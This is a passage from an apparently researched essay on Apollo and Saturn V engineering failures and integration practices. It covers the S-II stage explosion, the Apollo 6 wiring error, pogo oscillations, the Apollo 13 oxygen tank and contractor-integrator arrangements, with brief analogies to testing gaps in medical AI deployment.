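Rees also wrote, in a memo with only three copies, that the chance of losing the S-II-T in an explosion was "not zero". A crew in Mississippi destroyed the stage on 28 May 1966.

William Allen, who had arrived the previous month to run North American's operation there, described the accident in an interview with Bilstein for the *Stages to Saturn History Project*. A technician on one shift had disconnected the lines that sensed pressure in the tank. Before the next shift had reconnected them, the test conductor began to raise the pressure slightly for a check. With the lines disconnected, the gauge did not move. The tank's relief valve opened automatically, as it should have, but the crew mistook the escaping gas for a leak in the ground equipment and closed a valve to stop it. The pressure then built up until the tank ruptured.

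Allen remembered no injuries. According to Bilstein's history, the accident injured five men and sent two others to hospital for observation. Bilstein is probably the better source on that point, since Allen was talking years later about his own operation.

Von Braun saw nothing basically wrong with the stage's design and blamed management, procedure and human error. One shift had changed the state of the equipment without the next shift knowing. This interface was between shifts rather than companies, so an interface control document between North American and Boeing could not have prevented the error.

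In response, Allen stopped assuming that a qualified electrician was qualified to work on an S-II. New crew members at first only watched, then worked under instruction, and finally did the job while an instructor watched them. A board of senior managers assessed them at each level. Over about six months, Allen also cut the working week from seven days of twelve-hour shifts to five normal days, and he said the schedule did not suffer. He had reason to present his changes as a success, but tired people handing over to other tired people is a plausible cause of the earlier problems.

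Investigators also found tiny cracks in the wreckage near the rupture, and inspectors then found more in other stages. In May 1967 NASA took the S-II out of the first Saturn V, which was already assembled in Florida, and found a dozen imperfections that needed repair.

From late 1966, Marshall and North American worked together on the welding problems under a committee with a chairman from each. They dried the air in part of the factory, hung canvas around it and made workers brush their shoes. They also adopted a method Marshall had developed and used on the first stage, turning the tank while the welding torch stayed still. Even so, North American did not complete an error-free weld at the most troublesome joint until January 1968, when about half a dozen stages were left to build.

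By then the company had reorganised again. In May 1967, four months after the fatal fire in the Apollo command module, Atwood replaced Harrison Storms, the president of the division that built both the module and the S-II.

### What North American could say for itself

The company had bid on the stage before its size was settled. At a conference in June 1961, Marshall's officials told the four remaining bidders that the stage would be 8.13 metres across, or possibly 9.14. It ended up 10 metres across. One official acknowledged that the uncertainty "puts the monkey on your back", and explained that waiting for firm figures would have delayed the work by six weeks.

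Then the spacecraft grew heavier. To carry one more kilogram of payload, engineers had to remove about 14 kilograms from the first stage, four or five from the second, or one from the third. The third stage was the obvious place to cut, but Douglas was already producing it, and cutting 14 kilograms at a time from the first stage was impractical. NASA therefore looked to the S-II for the savings. This made sense for the rocket, but it meant that North American, the contractor least able to bear the burden, had to make a thin-walled stage thinner.

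Boeing had also received more help. Marshall had settled the main features of the first stage's design before Boeing signed its contract, and by the summer of 1962 Boeing had almost 500 people working at the centre. Marshall then built three of the ground-test stages and the first two flight stages itself. Allen gave this government head start as one reason why the other stages were ahead of his. At the time, Boeing's manager, George Stoner, asked von Braun why Marshall was picking on Boeing when it let Douglas and North American work on their own, but he later called the arrangement extremely fruitful.

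The comparison is not quite fair to North American, because Boeing's stage burned kerosene and was easier to build. Marshall's help also didn't prevent every problem with Boeing's stage. In October 1964 one of the first-stage test articles was 19 weeks behind schedule, and Marshall's manager for the stage complained that the S-II's troubles were hiding his own.

But North American had caused some of its own difficulties. It chose an aluminium alloy for its strength at very low temperatures, though the metal was hard to weld. It put the insulation on the outside of the hydrogen tank, where panels kept falling off until the company learned to spray the material on. It also insisted on the shared tank wall when Marshall doubted that the company could make one. These choices were defensible, and the shared wall worked, but together they left little room for poor planning.

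Greer thought Marshall eventually had so many engineers in the plant that NASA's red tape slowed the recovery. The Senate's space committee, by contrast, asked why NASA hadn't stepped in sooner. In a report that NASA (1968) has reproduced in part, it praised the Phillips review but said nobody had made clear why NASA's centres had let matters deteriorate so far beforehand. Von Braun's journal had recorded management problems at North American in 1963. Marshall seems to have seen the trouble early, acted late and then sent a large number of engineers at once. NASA also had trouble passing information upwards. James Webb, the head of the agency, had apparently never heard of the review before it became public after the fire.

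### One engine fails and another follows

Bilstein credits the finished S-II with a perfect record of successful missions, which is generous to Apollo 6. That flight, the Saturn V's second, left Florida without a crew on 4 April 1968. NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968), which Marshall prepared, gives the sequence for the second stage's five engines:

| Seconds after launch | Event |
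|---|---|
| 150 | The stage receives the command to start its engines |
| 319 | Engine 2 suddenly loses about 3 percent of its thrust but keeps running |
| 412.9 | Engine 2 shuts down |
| 414.2 | Engine 3, which is healthy, shuts down |

In engine 2, a small pipe carrying fuel to the igniter leaked. The igniter, a chamber that kept a flame burning inside the engine, then received too much oxygen for its fuel and became hot enough to eat away the metal around it. The damage eventually opened the high-pressure oxygen system, and the engine stopped.

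Rocketdyne had tested these engines many times on the ground without finding the weakness. The pipe had a flexible section called a bellows. On the ground, the extremely cold fuel inside covered the bellows with frost, which damped its vibration. In space there is no air to freeze, so no frost formed. When engineers ran fuel through eight of the pipes in a vacuum, all eight failed in the same place, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. The new design left out the bellows.

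Douglas's third stage used the same type of engine, which failed to restart in orbit on Apollo 6, probably because of the same leak. A weak pipe from a single supplier therefore seems to have disabled engines in two companies' stages.

Engine 3 was healthy but stopped because of a wiring error. Each engine had a prevalve, a shut-off valve in its liquid oxygen pipe, which the stage was supposed to close if that engine failed. Somebody had swapped the control wiring for engines 2 and 3, so when engine 2 stopped, the command to close its prevalve went to engine 3's instead and cut off engine 3's oxygen.

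The faulty connections very probably belonged to North American's stage, not to Rocketdyne's engines. According to *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2021), the prevalves were in the pipes that fed the engines, and the stage's own pneumatic system operated them. Rocketdyne was a division of North American, but it worked under its own NASA contract and wrote its own report on the engines. It is harder to say where the swap happened, because North American's people worked on the stage in California, in Mississippi and at the launch site, where they were still replacing parts in January 1968.

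Before Apollo 6, technicians already timed how quickly the prevalves moved. After the flight, NASA planned to use those tests to check each valve's wiring individually, which implies that nobody had done so before. If a technician commands all the valves to close together, they all close even if two of the wires are crossed. A normal engine shutdown would not have revealed the mistake either, because the engines stop together. The crossed wires could show up only if engine 2 or engine 3 stopped alone.

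Engine 5 stopped alone during a ground test in December 1967, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. If engine 2 had stopped instead, somebody might have noticed the wrong valve closing.

Marshall's change boards could not have caught the error, because nobody had proposed a change. The wires could lead to the wrong valves even if the drawings were correct. In the lessons for engineers in *Selected Saturn V History*, Urquhart (2010) gives the solution as attention to detail, checking and following procedures. That is sound advice, but a test that operates one valve at a time is better, because it can reveal a wiring error even when someone has not been paying attention.

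The swap also removed a safety margin. The rocket could cope with losing one engine, but its flight program did not allow for losing two, so it calculated the rocket's course as though only one had stopped. The remaining engines burned for almost a minute longer than planned, and the third stage made up some of the difference. The spacecraft reached orbit, but the orbit's high point was about 170 kilometres too high. Phillips called the stage's survival a "major unplanned accomplishment", while von Braun said, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon."

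### Pogo

Before any engines failed, the whole rocket had been shaking. Between about 110 and 140 seconds after launch, while the first stage was firing, it stretched and shortened roughly five times a second. Engineers called this pogo, after the pogo stick.

Pogo is a feedback loop:

1. An engine's thrust is never perfectly steady. Small variations push on the rocket's structure.

2. The structure vibrates lengthwise, and does so most readily at certain frequencies, like a tuning fork.

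3. The vibration disturbs the propellant in the long pipes that feed the engines. The fluid in a pipe has its own preferred frequency, like the air in an organ pipe.

4. The pressure at the engine's pump rises and falls, so the engine receives slightly more and then slightly less propellant. Its thrust varies in the same rhythm and pushes on the structure again.

Whether the shaking grows depends on how much of each push comes back. Suppose every cycle multiplies the vibration by a factor *g*. After *n* cycles:

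vibration = starting vibration × *g*ⁿ

At five cycles a second, 30 seconds contain 150 cycles. Over that time, the vibration shrinks to about a twentieth of its starting size if *g* is 0.98, and grows almost twentyfold if *g* is 1.02. These values are only illustrative. In a real rocket, *g* changes throughout the flight and other effects eventually limit the growth. But they show that a small change in one part of the loop can make a harmless vibration dangerous.

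The danger was greatest when the structure's natural frequency matched that of the pipes supplying oxygen to the engines. This happened for a short time as the first stage burned its propellant, because the rocket's frequency changed as it became lighter. Curtis Larsen's *NASA Experience with Pogo in Human Spaceflight Vehicles* gives a peak of 0.6 g at the command module. NASA had set a limit of 0.25 g for Gemini, the previous programme, so that astronauts could read their instruments.

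The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, had seemed nearly flawless five months earlier. When engineers looked at its data again they found a smaller oscillation that they had overlooked. Several things had changed between the flights:

- Apollo 4 carried a crude weight in place of the lunar module, while Apollo 6 carried a realistic test model. The total weight of the spacecraft differed by only 100 pounds (45 kilograms), but Larsen says the different distribution of weight helped raise the gain of the loop by more than half.
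- The first stage had rigid oxygen pipes instead of flexible ones, because the flexible ones had been hard to manufacture. Urquhart thinks the flexible pipes had helped to protect Apollo 4.
- Two of the engines happened to be tuned to the same frequency, which probably made the shaking worse, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

The sources differ on which change mattered most, and the effects may be hard to separate. None of the changes needed to involve a defective part. The test model was more accurate than its predecessor, the pipes carried oxygen well, and the engines worked. Marshall could not blame a contractor for poor assembly either, because it had assembled this first stage in its own shops, as Drew Ex Machina's *Apollo 6* (2018) points out.

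The new pipes are a particularly hard case for change control. They joined the same tank to the same engines as the old ones, so a board could check whether they fitted, leaked or weighed too much and find nothing wrong. To object, someone would have had to know that the flexibility of an oxygen pipe affected how the whole rocket, including the spacecraft, vibrated.

NASA had considered pogo beforehand, and Larsen says the stage contractors had investigated it and certified that their own designs would be free of it. Their models used inadequate data and neglected how a pump could amplify a change in pressure. Even with better models, the builder of a first stage could not certify it alone, because the same stage can be stable under one spacecraft and unstable under another.

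A triage assistant could develop a similar loop. Nurses might write shorter notes about patients the assistant ranks low. The software firm might train the next version on those notes, and that version might rank such patients even lower. The laboratory, the software firm and the hospital could each test their own part and find nothing wrong.

### Finding a fix for the whole rocket

Fixing one part of a loop can make the whole worse. In 1962 the builders of the Titan II, the missile that later launched Gemini, fitted surge-absorbing devices to its oxidiser pipes. The vibration rose to 5 g and shut the engines down early. Engineers later worked out that the oscillation in the oxidiser pipes had been partly cancelling one in the fuel pipes, so the missile needed devices on both.

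Marshall was responsible for the Saturn V's stability during launch, but it could not solve the problem alone. The joint working group drew people from NASA, industry and universities, and at one point 1,000 engineers were working on pogo. George Hage, Phillips's deputy, led the effort until Rees was free to take over. Houston had to be involved because the spacecraft was part of the loop. Marshall asked whether a crew could have tolerated the shaking. If so, the next Saturn V could carry astronauts even without a cure, but Houston said no.

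The group wanted a remedy that it could test on the ground with little new hardware. One idea was to bubble helium into the oxygen pipes, since gas makes the contents of a pipe springier and changes their frequency. In late May Rocketdyne tried this on an engine in California, and the oscillation got worse in four of the first six tests. Marshall also tried it and saw no oscillation. Other tests showed that the bubbles affected the frequency so strongly that engineers could not control it reliably in flight.

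They settled on trapping the helium instead. The first stage's prevalves, which did the same job as the valves involved in the S-II's wiring error, contained cavities that could hold gas. Technicians would fill these with helium about ten minutes before launch to cushion pressure surges, which moved the pipes' frequency away from the structure's. The change was small because the rocket already carried helium to pressurise its tanks.

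Engineers tested the modified valves in California and at Marshall, and checked their mathematical models against earlier flights and test firings. The Aerospace Corporation, which had helped explain the Titan II's problem, did its own analysis and agreed with the solution. Phillips accepted it on 15 July, a little over three months after the flight. A complete first stage passed a test firing with the new system in August, and in December Apollo 8 carried three astronauts to the Moon with no sign of first-stage pogo.

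A central integrator was very useful here because no contractor had to admit fault before work could begin, and the group could break the loop at the easiest place, regardless of whose part had changed. The integrator also kept separate problems separate. Part of the casing around the lunar module had torn off during the shaking, but the investigators generally agreed that pogo was a less likely cause than trapped air and moisture, which had expanded as the casing heated up. Curing the pogo alone would not have fixed this, so they also drilled holes in the casing to let the pressure out.

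### The oscillation that NASA decided to live with

On Apollo 8, the first stage no longer had pogo, but the second stage did. Near the end of the S-II's burn, its centre engine began to vibrate against its support beams about 18 times a second. The astronauts noticed the motion, but it was small by the time it reached them. NASA treated it as a load for the structure to withstand rather than an instability to remove, and some engineers called it "mini-pogo".

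The record over the next flights, from Larsen and Urquhart, runs as follows.

| Flight | Vibration at the centre engine | What NASA did next |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 8 | Noticeable near the end of the burn | Raised the pressure in the oxygen tank |
| Apollo 9 | 12 g, against a structural limit of 15 g | Began shutting the centre engine down a minute or so early |
| Apollo 10 | None seen, with limited instruments | Kept the early shutdown |
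| Apollo 11 | A small episode | Kept the early shutdown |
| Apollo 12 | Four episodes, up to 8 g | Flew Apollo 13 without a suppressor |
| Apollo 13 | An estimated 34 g | Fitted a suppressor |

This record contained warnings. According to the models, raising the tank pressure on Apollo 9 should have reduced the vibration, but it increased it. Shutting down the centre engine early dealt with shaking at the end of the burn, where it had appeared on Apollo 8 and 9. On Apollo 12 the shaking came much earlier, when the centre engine still had minutes to run. The flights that seemed free of vibration were less reassuring than they appeared, because their instruments could have missed it.

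NASA relied on the vibration being self-limiting. It had grown on several flights and then stopped growing, and analysis predicted that it would stay below 15 g. The contractor had developed a suppressor for the centre engine in time for Apollo 13, but NASA decided to fly without it. Fitting and checking it on a rocket already waiting to fly would have been difficult and might have delayed the launch. The suppressor could also fail itself, perhaps by filling only partly with gas.

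Apollo 13 took off on 11 April 1970. The second stage had two episodes of pogo much like the earlier ones, then a third that kept growing. The vibration exceeded the range of the instrument measuring it. A sensor then registered low pressure in one engine's combustion chamber and shut that engine down. Investigators estimated that the structure could have survived only one more cycle of growth. The other four engines carried the spacecraft into orbit. The public has largely forgotten the episode because an oxygen tank exploded two days later.

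The decision was not reckless, given the worries about the suppressor and an analysis that appeared to support waiting. But the evidence was weaker than it looked. In a 1970 guide for NASA, Sheldon Rubin of the Aerospace Corporation noted that pogo could vary greatly between flights of almost identical rockets, so five survivable flights were little evidence that the sixth would be survivable. He recommended eliminating the instability rather than trying to tolerate it.

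NASA had measurements of this fault from several flights, authority over the design and a remedy within reach. Neither a supplier nor the division of work between companies had hidden the fault. NASA had assembled 1,000 engineers to cure the first stage's pogo, but it judged the second stage's pogo acceptable, largely because the oscillation had done no serious harm so far.

Every later Saturn V that carried astronauts to the Moon had the suppressor on the S-II's centre engine. NASA never fitted one to the third stage. It continued to monitor that stage's occasional oscillations, which it still considered local and self-limiting.

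## Apollo 13's oxygen tank: a changed requirement that did not reach a part

The oxygen tank that failed on Apollo 13 was in the spacecraft's service module, which carried the main engine and most of the oxygen, water and power, and was not part of the Saturn V. NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston managed the spacecraft, while Marshall managed the rocket. But Houston relied on much the same specifications, change boards and formal reviews as Marshall, and the accident shows how these controls could fail further down the chain of suppliers.

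North American, which also built the S-II, was Houston's prime contractor for the service module. It hired Beech Aircraft, of Boulder, Colorado, to make the oxygen tanks. Beech bought many of the parts from other companies, including two small switches inside each tank from Metals and Controls Corporation, so there were three contracts between NASA and the company that made the switches.

### From 28 volts to 65

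The tank held up to 320 pounds (145 kilograms) of cold oxygen under high pressure. As the astronauts and the spacecraft's fuel cells used the oxygen, the pressure fell, and two electric heaters raised it again. Two fans stirred the contents. Each heater had a thermostatic switch, which should have opened to cut off the current if the temperature reached about 80°F (27°C).

Most of the dates below come from *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, part of NASA's report on the accident.

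| Date | Document | Voltage for the heaters |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | North American's specification to Beech | 28 |
| 1963 | Beech's specification to the switch maker | 28 |
| February 1965 | North American's revised specification to Beech | 28 in flight, 65 on the ground to pressurise the tank |
| July 1965 | Beech's revised specification to the switch maker | No change to the switch's rating |
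| By March 1970 | Houston's test document for the launch site | 65 to 85 on the ground, with no time limit |

North American had created the new requirement itself when it built the Kennedy Space Center's ground equipment with a 65-volt supply to pressurise the tanks faster. The heat from a heater of fixed resistance rises with the square of the voltage, so 65 volts produces (65/28)², or about 5.4, times as much heat as 28 volts.

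Beech received the new figure but did not pass it on. The switches kept their old rating of 7 amps at 30 volts, according to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*. This caused no trouble while the tanks were being pressurised, because a closed switch could carry the current at 65 volts. But when a switch opens, current can jump the gap between its contacts as an electric arc. At 65 volts, the arc was strong enough to weld these contacts together.

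### Tests that kept the switches cold

Nobody noticed for five years because no test required the switches to open with the heater current running through them. Beech checked that they opened and closed in an oven, but tested only whether the circuit was complete. Its acceptance tests also ran the heaters on 65 volts of alternating current, but about 100 pounds of oxygen remained in the tank at the end of the longest one, presumably enough to keep the switches cold and closed.

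Normal use did not test the switches either. In flight, a switch would open only if the tank was almost empty. On the ground, technicians had used the heaters only when the tanks were fairly full. The Review Board pointed out that tanks of this series had worked for thousands of hours in space, but the switches had never had to open, so this record was no evidence about them.

### Eight hours at Kennedy

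The tank that failed had another fault, which was fairly harmless by itself. Technicians filled and drained the tank through a tube whose segments could fit together loosely even if each was within tolerance. In October 1968, workers at North American's plant in Downey, California, tried to lift out the shelf holding the tank but had left one bolt in place. The lifting fixture broke and the shelf dropped about two inches, which may have knocked the tube out of position. North American recorded the accident, repeated its usual tests and passed the tank. None of those tests used liquid oxygen, so they could not have revealed a leak in the tube.

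On 23 March 1970, less than three weeks before launch, technicians at Kennedy tried to drain the tank to about half full during a countdown rehearsal. It stopped at 92 percent. The gas that should have pushed the oxygen out was probably leaking through the displaced tube. They tried again on 27 March, and the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* gives the sequence:

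1. Venting the tank reduced its contents from 83 percent to 65 percent.

2. The normal draining procedure had no effect, even at higher pressures.

3. The technicians turned on the heaters, at 65 volts, to boil off the remaining oxygen. About an hour and a half later they turned on the fans as well.

4. After six hours of heating, the tank was still 35 percent full. They left the heaters on and began to raise the pressure and then release it.

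5. Five of these cycles emptied the tank. By then the heaters had been on for about eight hours.

Early in this process the switches warmed up, started to open and welded shut. With nothing to cut off the current, parts of the heater assembly probably reached about 1000°F (540°C), and the heat severely damaged the Teflon insulation on nearby fan wires. The recorded temperature went off the top of its scale. Meters on the control panel would also have shown that the current never stopped, but nobody recognised the problem. On 30 March the technicians partly filled the tank as a test and used the heaters to empty it again.

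They had broken no written limit, since Houston's document allowed 65 to 85 volts and 9 to 17 amps with no time limit. Engineers from NASA and North American signed off on the new procedure, as the rules required, after discussing the problem with Houston and with a Beech engineer by telephone. They assumed the switches would protect the tank.

North American's specification mentioned 65 volts only for pressurising the tank, but Houston's document allowed 65 volts without that condition. Beech could say that its switches had always worked during pressurisation, and Kennedy could say that it had stayed within Houston's limits. When the Review Board called the specifications inadequate, it was criticising their contents rather than anyone's failure to follow them.

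### The decision to fly

Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged equipment around it. NASA's managers therefore wanted to know whether the tank was safe to fly, and concentrated on the loose tube. Beech found that if the tube short-circuited the oxygen gauge, the short would release only about 7 millijoules of energy, too little to do harm. This was a sound answer to the question the managers had asked, and when the gauge did short-circuit during the flight, the short did no damage.

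The Project Management Panel, which investigated for the Review Board, found that the managers had been working with incomplete and incorrect information:

- The two NASA managers leading the inquiry, one from Kennedy and one from Houston, did not know about the dropped shelf or the eight hours of heating. Key people at North American's plant knew about both.
- The NASA managers believed that Beech used a different draining procedure, so they saw little significance in the tank having drained normally there. The procedures were partly similar, which suggested that something inside the tank had changed since.
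- They also believed that a tank from a test spacecraft had been difficult to drain. Engineers took it apart, found a loose tube and thought they had confirmed the explanation. That tank had probably drained normally.

Much of this information came from people's memories and long telephone calls. The tank's history was in the files, but nobody consulted it before deciding to fly. The managers later said the correct information could have changed their decision, though none was certain it would have. Even with the full history, they would have had to realise that the switches could not protect the tank, which nobody at Houston, Kennedy or North American knew.

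Nearly 56 hours into the flight, Mission Control asked the crew to turn on the fans. Anderson says in *A Case Study of the Failure on Apollo 13* that a controller wanted to compare the two oxygen tanks because the gauge in one was giving strange readings. A short circuit in the damaged fan wires released at least 10 joules, more than a thousand times the energy Beech had considered, and set fire to the insulation.

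The pressure rose for about a minute before the tank failed. The escaping oxygen blew a panel off the service module, and the other oxygen tank began to leak. Without oxygen, the fuel cells could not supply power, so the three astronauts used the lunar module as a lifeboat to get home.

### Poor interface control or missing tests?

The Review Board attributed the accident to an unusual combination of mistakes and a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design", rather than to chance. NASA, North American and Beech all failed to notice the unsuitable switches, and the Board called this "a serious oversight in which all parties shared".

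There is a good case that interface control failed. The connection between Kennedy's power supply and the tank's heaters was an interface, and North American was responsible for the equipment on both sides. Neither North American nor Houston checked that the switches could handle the ground supply. They had several chances to, including design reviews in 1965 and March 1966 and an inspection of the finished design that November. The Project Management Panel found that the design reviewers had paid too little attention to the switch ratings.

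The March 1966 review also fixed the approved design. After that, Houston's system had five levels of change control, and Beech had a board of its own, but nobody had proposed changing the switch.

The opposing view is that the controls worked, but the tests did not cover the way people used the tank. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel came close to this view in a letter included in the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 13 Mission Review* (1970). The panel blamed human judgment more than the management system's requirements. The records partly support this view, since people had filed the required reports and obtained the required signatures.

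At the hearing, Rocco Petrone, the Apollo Program Director, described the overheating as "abuse" that the designers could not have foreseen. James Gehrig, the committee's staff director, objected that NASA had made the same mistake before the fatal Apollo fire of 1967, when it relied on keeping sparks away from fuel and pure oxygen. Petrone replied that the tank was different because its wiring was sealed inside and had passed a high-voltage test after assembly, and nobody had expected later damage. That reasoning is understandable, but "abuse" is an odd word for a procedure that stayed within the voltage and current limits in NASA's own document.

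The wrong switches got into the tank because of poor interface control and stayed there because of inadequate testing. The missing test seems the more serious failure. A reviewer would have had to think of comparing the switch's rating with the ground supply, but a test with the heater current on would have exposed the mismatch even if nobody suspected it. When investigators ran such tests after the accident, the contacts welded shut. The crossed valve wires on Apollo 6 had also stayed in place until launch because a test was missing.

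The controls had a weakness, because they allowed people who did not fully understand the inside of the tank to approve a new way of heating it. Two of the Review Board's nine recommendations dealt with this. The Board recommended that if a critical system developed a fault shortly before launch, NASA should review all the system's earlier faults, including those already explained, and involve an expert who knew the system well. It also recommended that Houston make sure that it and its prime contractors understood the parts made by subcontractors and their suppliers. Marshall's contractor penetration had a similar purpose.

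A fine-tuner or deployer can also use a base model in conditions that its provider never tested. If the laboratory tests its model mainly on short conversations but allows much longer inputs, the hospital could enter forty pages of notes, stay within the written limit and still rely on untested behaviour. Fine-tuning can also cause problems by changing the model's safeguards. The comparison with Apollo 13 does not extend to the remedy. Engineers could test whether a switch opened at 65 volts, but a language model has no comparable rating, and success with one set of notes does not guarantee success with the next. Kennedy's engineers could also telephone Beech, while the hospital may have no contact at the laboratory.

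### What followed for NASA and the firms

NASA decided to remove the thermostatic switches and fans from the tanks, replace the Teflon-coated wires with steel-sheathed ones and add a third oxygen tank. It postponed Apollo 14 until at least 31 January 1971. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told the Senate committee that the changes would cost $10 million to $15 million, which NASA planned to pay from its Apollo budget.

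Paine also said that NASA could not blame the accident on any one person or organisation. Under North American's contract, NASA would consider the failure when setting the company's 1970 award fee, but would also consider how well the company carried out the repairs. Paine testified in June, before NASA had set the fee, so his testimony does not show whether North American lost any money. Beech's contract was with North American, so NASA paid Beech no fee that it could reduce.

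North American's share price fell 3.5 percent in the week of the accident, according to Financial History (2012). Boeing's fell 5.5 percent, although Boeing had not made the tank, so these falls are weak evidence of whom investors blamed.

Grumman built the lunar module under a contract that based its fee on performance during a lunar landing, but Apollo 13 never landed. NASA was still working out how much of the fee Grumman had earned by keeping the crew alive.

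## When a contractor does the integrating: General Electric, Boeing and later defence programmes

NASA used its own engineers to integrate Apollo, but its headquarters hired General Electric (GE) to help in 1962 and Boeing after the 1967 fire. About forty years later, the US Army and the Coast Guard put companies in charge of integrating whole programmes. Each of these companies either made parts of the system it was checking or competed with the firms that did.

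### General Electric in 1962

NASA headquarters could not by itself keep track of the connections between Apollo's parts. The launch site alone had more than 34,000 items of ground equipment, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration*. On 26 February 1962 NASA contracted General Electric to build equipment for checking rockets and spacecraft before launch, assess their reliability, and make sure that all the parts worked together.

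Brainerd Holmes, who ran manned space flight at headquarters, told Congress that GE's third task was to study whether the two sides of each interface were compatible. An interface might carry an electrical signal, or fluid from a quarter-inch tube into a two-inch pipe. GE's people would work in the NASA centres and the contractors' plants and send headquarters the information it needed to coordinate them.

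The centres welcomed GE's help with checkout and reliability but did not want the company to handle integration. On 10 April the directors of Marshall and of the launch organisation in Florida met in Huntsville and agreed to resist. They saw integration as their own responsibility, and Marshall had laboratories that could do it.

North American, Boeing and Douglas had a different objection. To find out whether their stages fitted together, GE would have needed to look at their files, and as a competitor it might bid against them for the next contract. Boeing wanted no unannounced visits from GE, and neither did Chrysler, which built first stages for the smaller Saturn I. Neither company could see how GE would help it. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* quotes Edward Miller of GE, who said that people in Houston "considered us Headquarters spies". Houston's Apollo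 manager warned GE, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order that his office had approved.

Holmes gave way in stages, first telling the centres in May that GE would work for them and would not direct the stage contractors. On 29 August the three centres agreed that they would need no "overall integration guidance from either GE or Headquarters". GE's managers joined the meeting the next day and learned, to their dismay, that the centres had reduced the company to a supporting role.

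That did not fully end the dispute, because the centres could say only what GE should not do. NASA did not settle it until August 1963. GE kept the checkout and reliability work and served headquarters as a management consultant and data processor, but it would not manage the development of the rocket or the spacecraft. The contract still came to more than $615 million, much of it for checkout equipment at Kennedy.

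The centres were partly protecting their own authority, and all three sometimes held back information that might weaken it. Headquarters therefore had reason to want to know more about their work. At an early headquarters review meeting, Holmes's deputy Joseph Shea discovered that Marshall was struggling with unstable combustion in the first stage's engines while an offer of help from NASA's leading propulsion centre went unanswered.

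But headquarters found a way to get that view without GE. The three centre directors had been settling disputes between their technical panels themselves, and von Braun thought they sometimes compromised when they should have chosen the best solution. In May 1963 he suggested to Shea that headquarters take part. This led to the Panel Review Board, which decided on changes when the centres could not agree. Headquarters officials could be stubborn or badly informed, but they had no commercial interest in any of the rocket's stages.

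### Boeing checks Boeing

After the fire, NASA hired Boeing for what it called Technical Integration and Evaluation, or TIE. At Kennedy the contract covered twelve areas:

- programme integration
- engineering evaluation
- programme control
- interface and configuration management
- safety
- testing
- design certification reviews
- flight readiness reviews
- logistics
- mission analysis
- the Apollo Space System Engineering Team
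- programme assurance

NASA spent $73 million on the contract in one year. According to Apollo Explorer, Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy, a sixth of all those it sent to NASA's sites. That implies a total of about 4,600 people, three times the 1,500 in HeraldNet's account of Boeing's help.

Many of the Kennedy Space Center's staff thought NASA was trying to impress Congress, and believed they could do the work themselves. Boeing had expanded its team so quickly that the quality of its work was uneven. It also struggled to get data from NASA and the other contractors. GE had met the same reluctance five years earlier.

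Boeing's staff did find problems that others had missed. At Kennedy, insulation hid the colours on pipes, and labels gave the wrong sources for propellants and gases. Like the crossed valve wires on Apollo 6, this was a fault in the connections between working parts, and Apollo Explorer suggests it might have caused a disaster. Boeing's staff also tracked down late equipment, sped up necessary changes and cut irrelevant material from the interface control documents. Even so, Apollo Explorer says it is hard to judge how much the contract contributed.

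A congressional subcommittee asked why NASA was paying Boeing to inspect its own work, since one part of the company was now checking the part that built the first stage. George Mueller, who had succeeded Holmes, replied that the contract extended work Boeing was already doing to help integrate the Saturn V. When a committee staff member pointed out that Boeing had had problems with its own share of the rocket, Mueller answered that nothing succeeds like success. He thought nobody would question the details if Apollo reached the Moon.

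Neither reply answers the objection. Boeing's experience was a good reason to hire it, but experience does not make a company impartial about its own stage. A successful landing could not show whether Boeing had judged itself fairly, because thousands of other people were also checking the rocket.

The contract's limits are a better defence. NASA kept the final technical decisions and renewed the arrangement one year at a time. Apollo Explorer adds that GE's contract had been permanent and would have given GE access to competitors' files. The point about access is a weak contrast, since Boeing also competed with the firms whose data it wanted. The conflict of interest was tolerable because Marshall had built some of these stages itself, so NASA could check Boeing's advice.

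### The case for hiring an integrator

By the early 2000s, many government agencies no longer had enough engineers to manage their largest projects. The Department of Defense says it cut the staff who buy and manage its equipment by more than half between 1994 and 2005. Agencies turned to lead systems integrators, contractors that run a large programme for the government. Such a contractor might write the requirements, choose the suppliers, manage them and test what they delivered (Grasso, *Defense Acquisition*, 2010). Supporters argued that companies knew fast-moving commercial technology better than officials did and could make better choices about the system as a whole.

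The Army had a strong case for using an outside integrator. Its Future Combat Systems programme, which began development in 2003, was supposed to replace most of its fighting equipment with manned and unmanned vehicles linked by a new information network. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) lists 14 major systems, about 100 network interfaces and an estimated 63 million lines of software. The Army knew a lot about tanks but much less about software and networks. Its infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches had also been developing equipment separately for decades, and the results often worked badly together, whereas an outside company could work with all the branches at once.

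So the Army hired Boeing as lead integrator, with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) as its main helper. The Coast Guard reasoned similarly when it set out to replace its ageing ships and aircraft. Both agencies were realistic in seeing that they had too few engineers to do the integration themselves, but the same shortage made it hard for them to supervise a contractor doing it.

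### Future Combat Systems

Unlike NASA on the Saturn V, the Army contracted only with Boeing, which contracted with the companies making the vehicles. The Army could veto Boeing's choice of main suppliers, and the two made decisions jointly in mixed teams. The integrator had 28 people for every one from the Army on the team that developed the network, and about 15 for every one on the manned vehicles team, where the Army had more expertise. Some of the people representing the Army were also contractors.

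The main contract was worth $17.5 billion, of which up to $2.3 billion was Boeing's fee. About half the fee was fixed and half depended on performance. GAO's figures show when Boeing could earn it:

| Period | Fixed fee | Incentive fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the critical design review in 2011 | $979 million | $945 million | $1,924 million |
| After the review, 2012 to 2015 | $155 million | $199 million | $354 million |

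Boeing could therefore collect 84 percent of its fee before anyone had shown that the prototypes worked, separately or together. GAO had found that most cost growth in weapons programmes came after this review, once building and testing began. The Army wanted to reward good work early because it thought contractors usually saved their best efforts for production. That aim was sensible, but paying so much early left little of the fee to reward success at the end.

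The conditions for the incentive fee were also mild. Boeing earned the full amount of one payment of about $100 million, which required, among other things, an updated analysis of how effective the force would be. The analysis did not have to show that the force would be effective.

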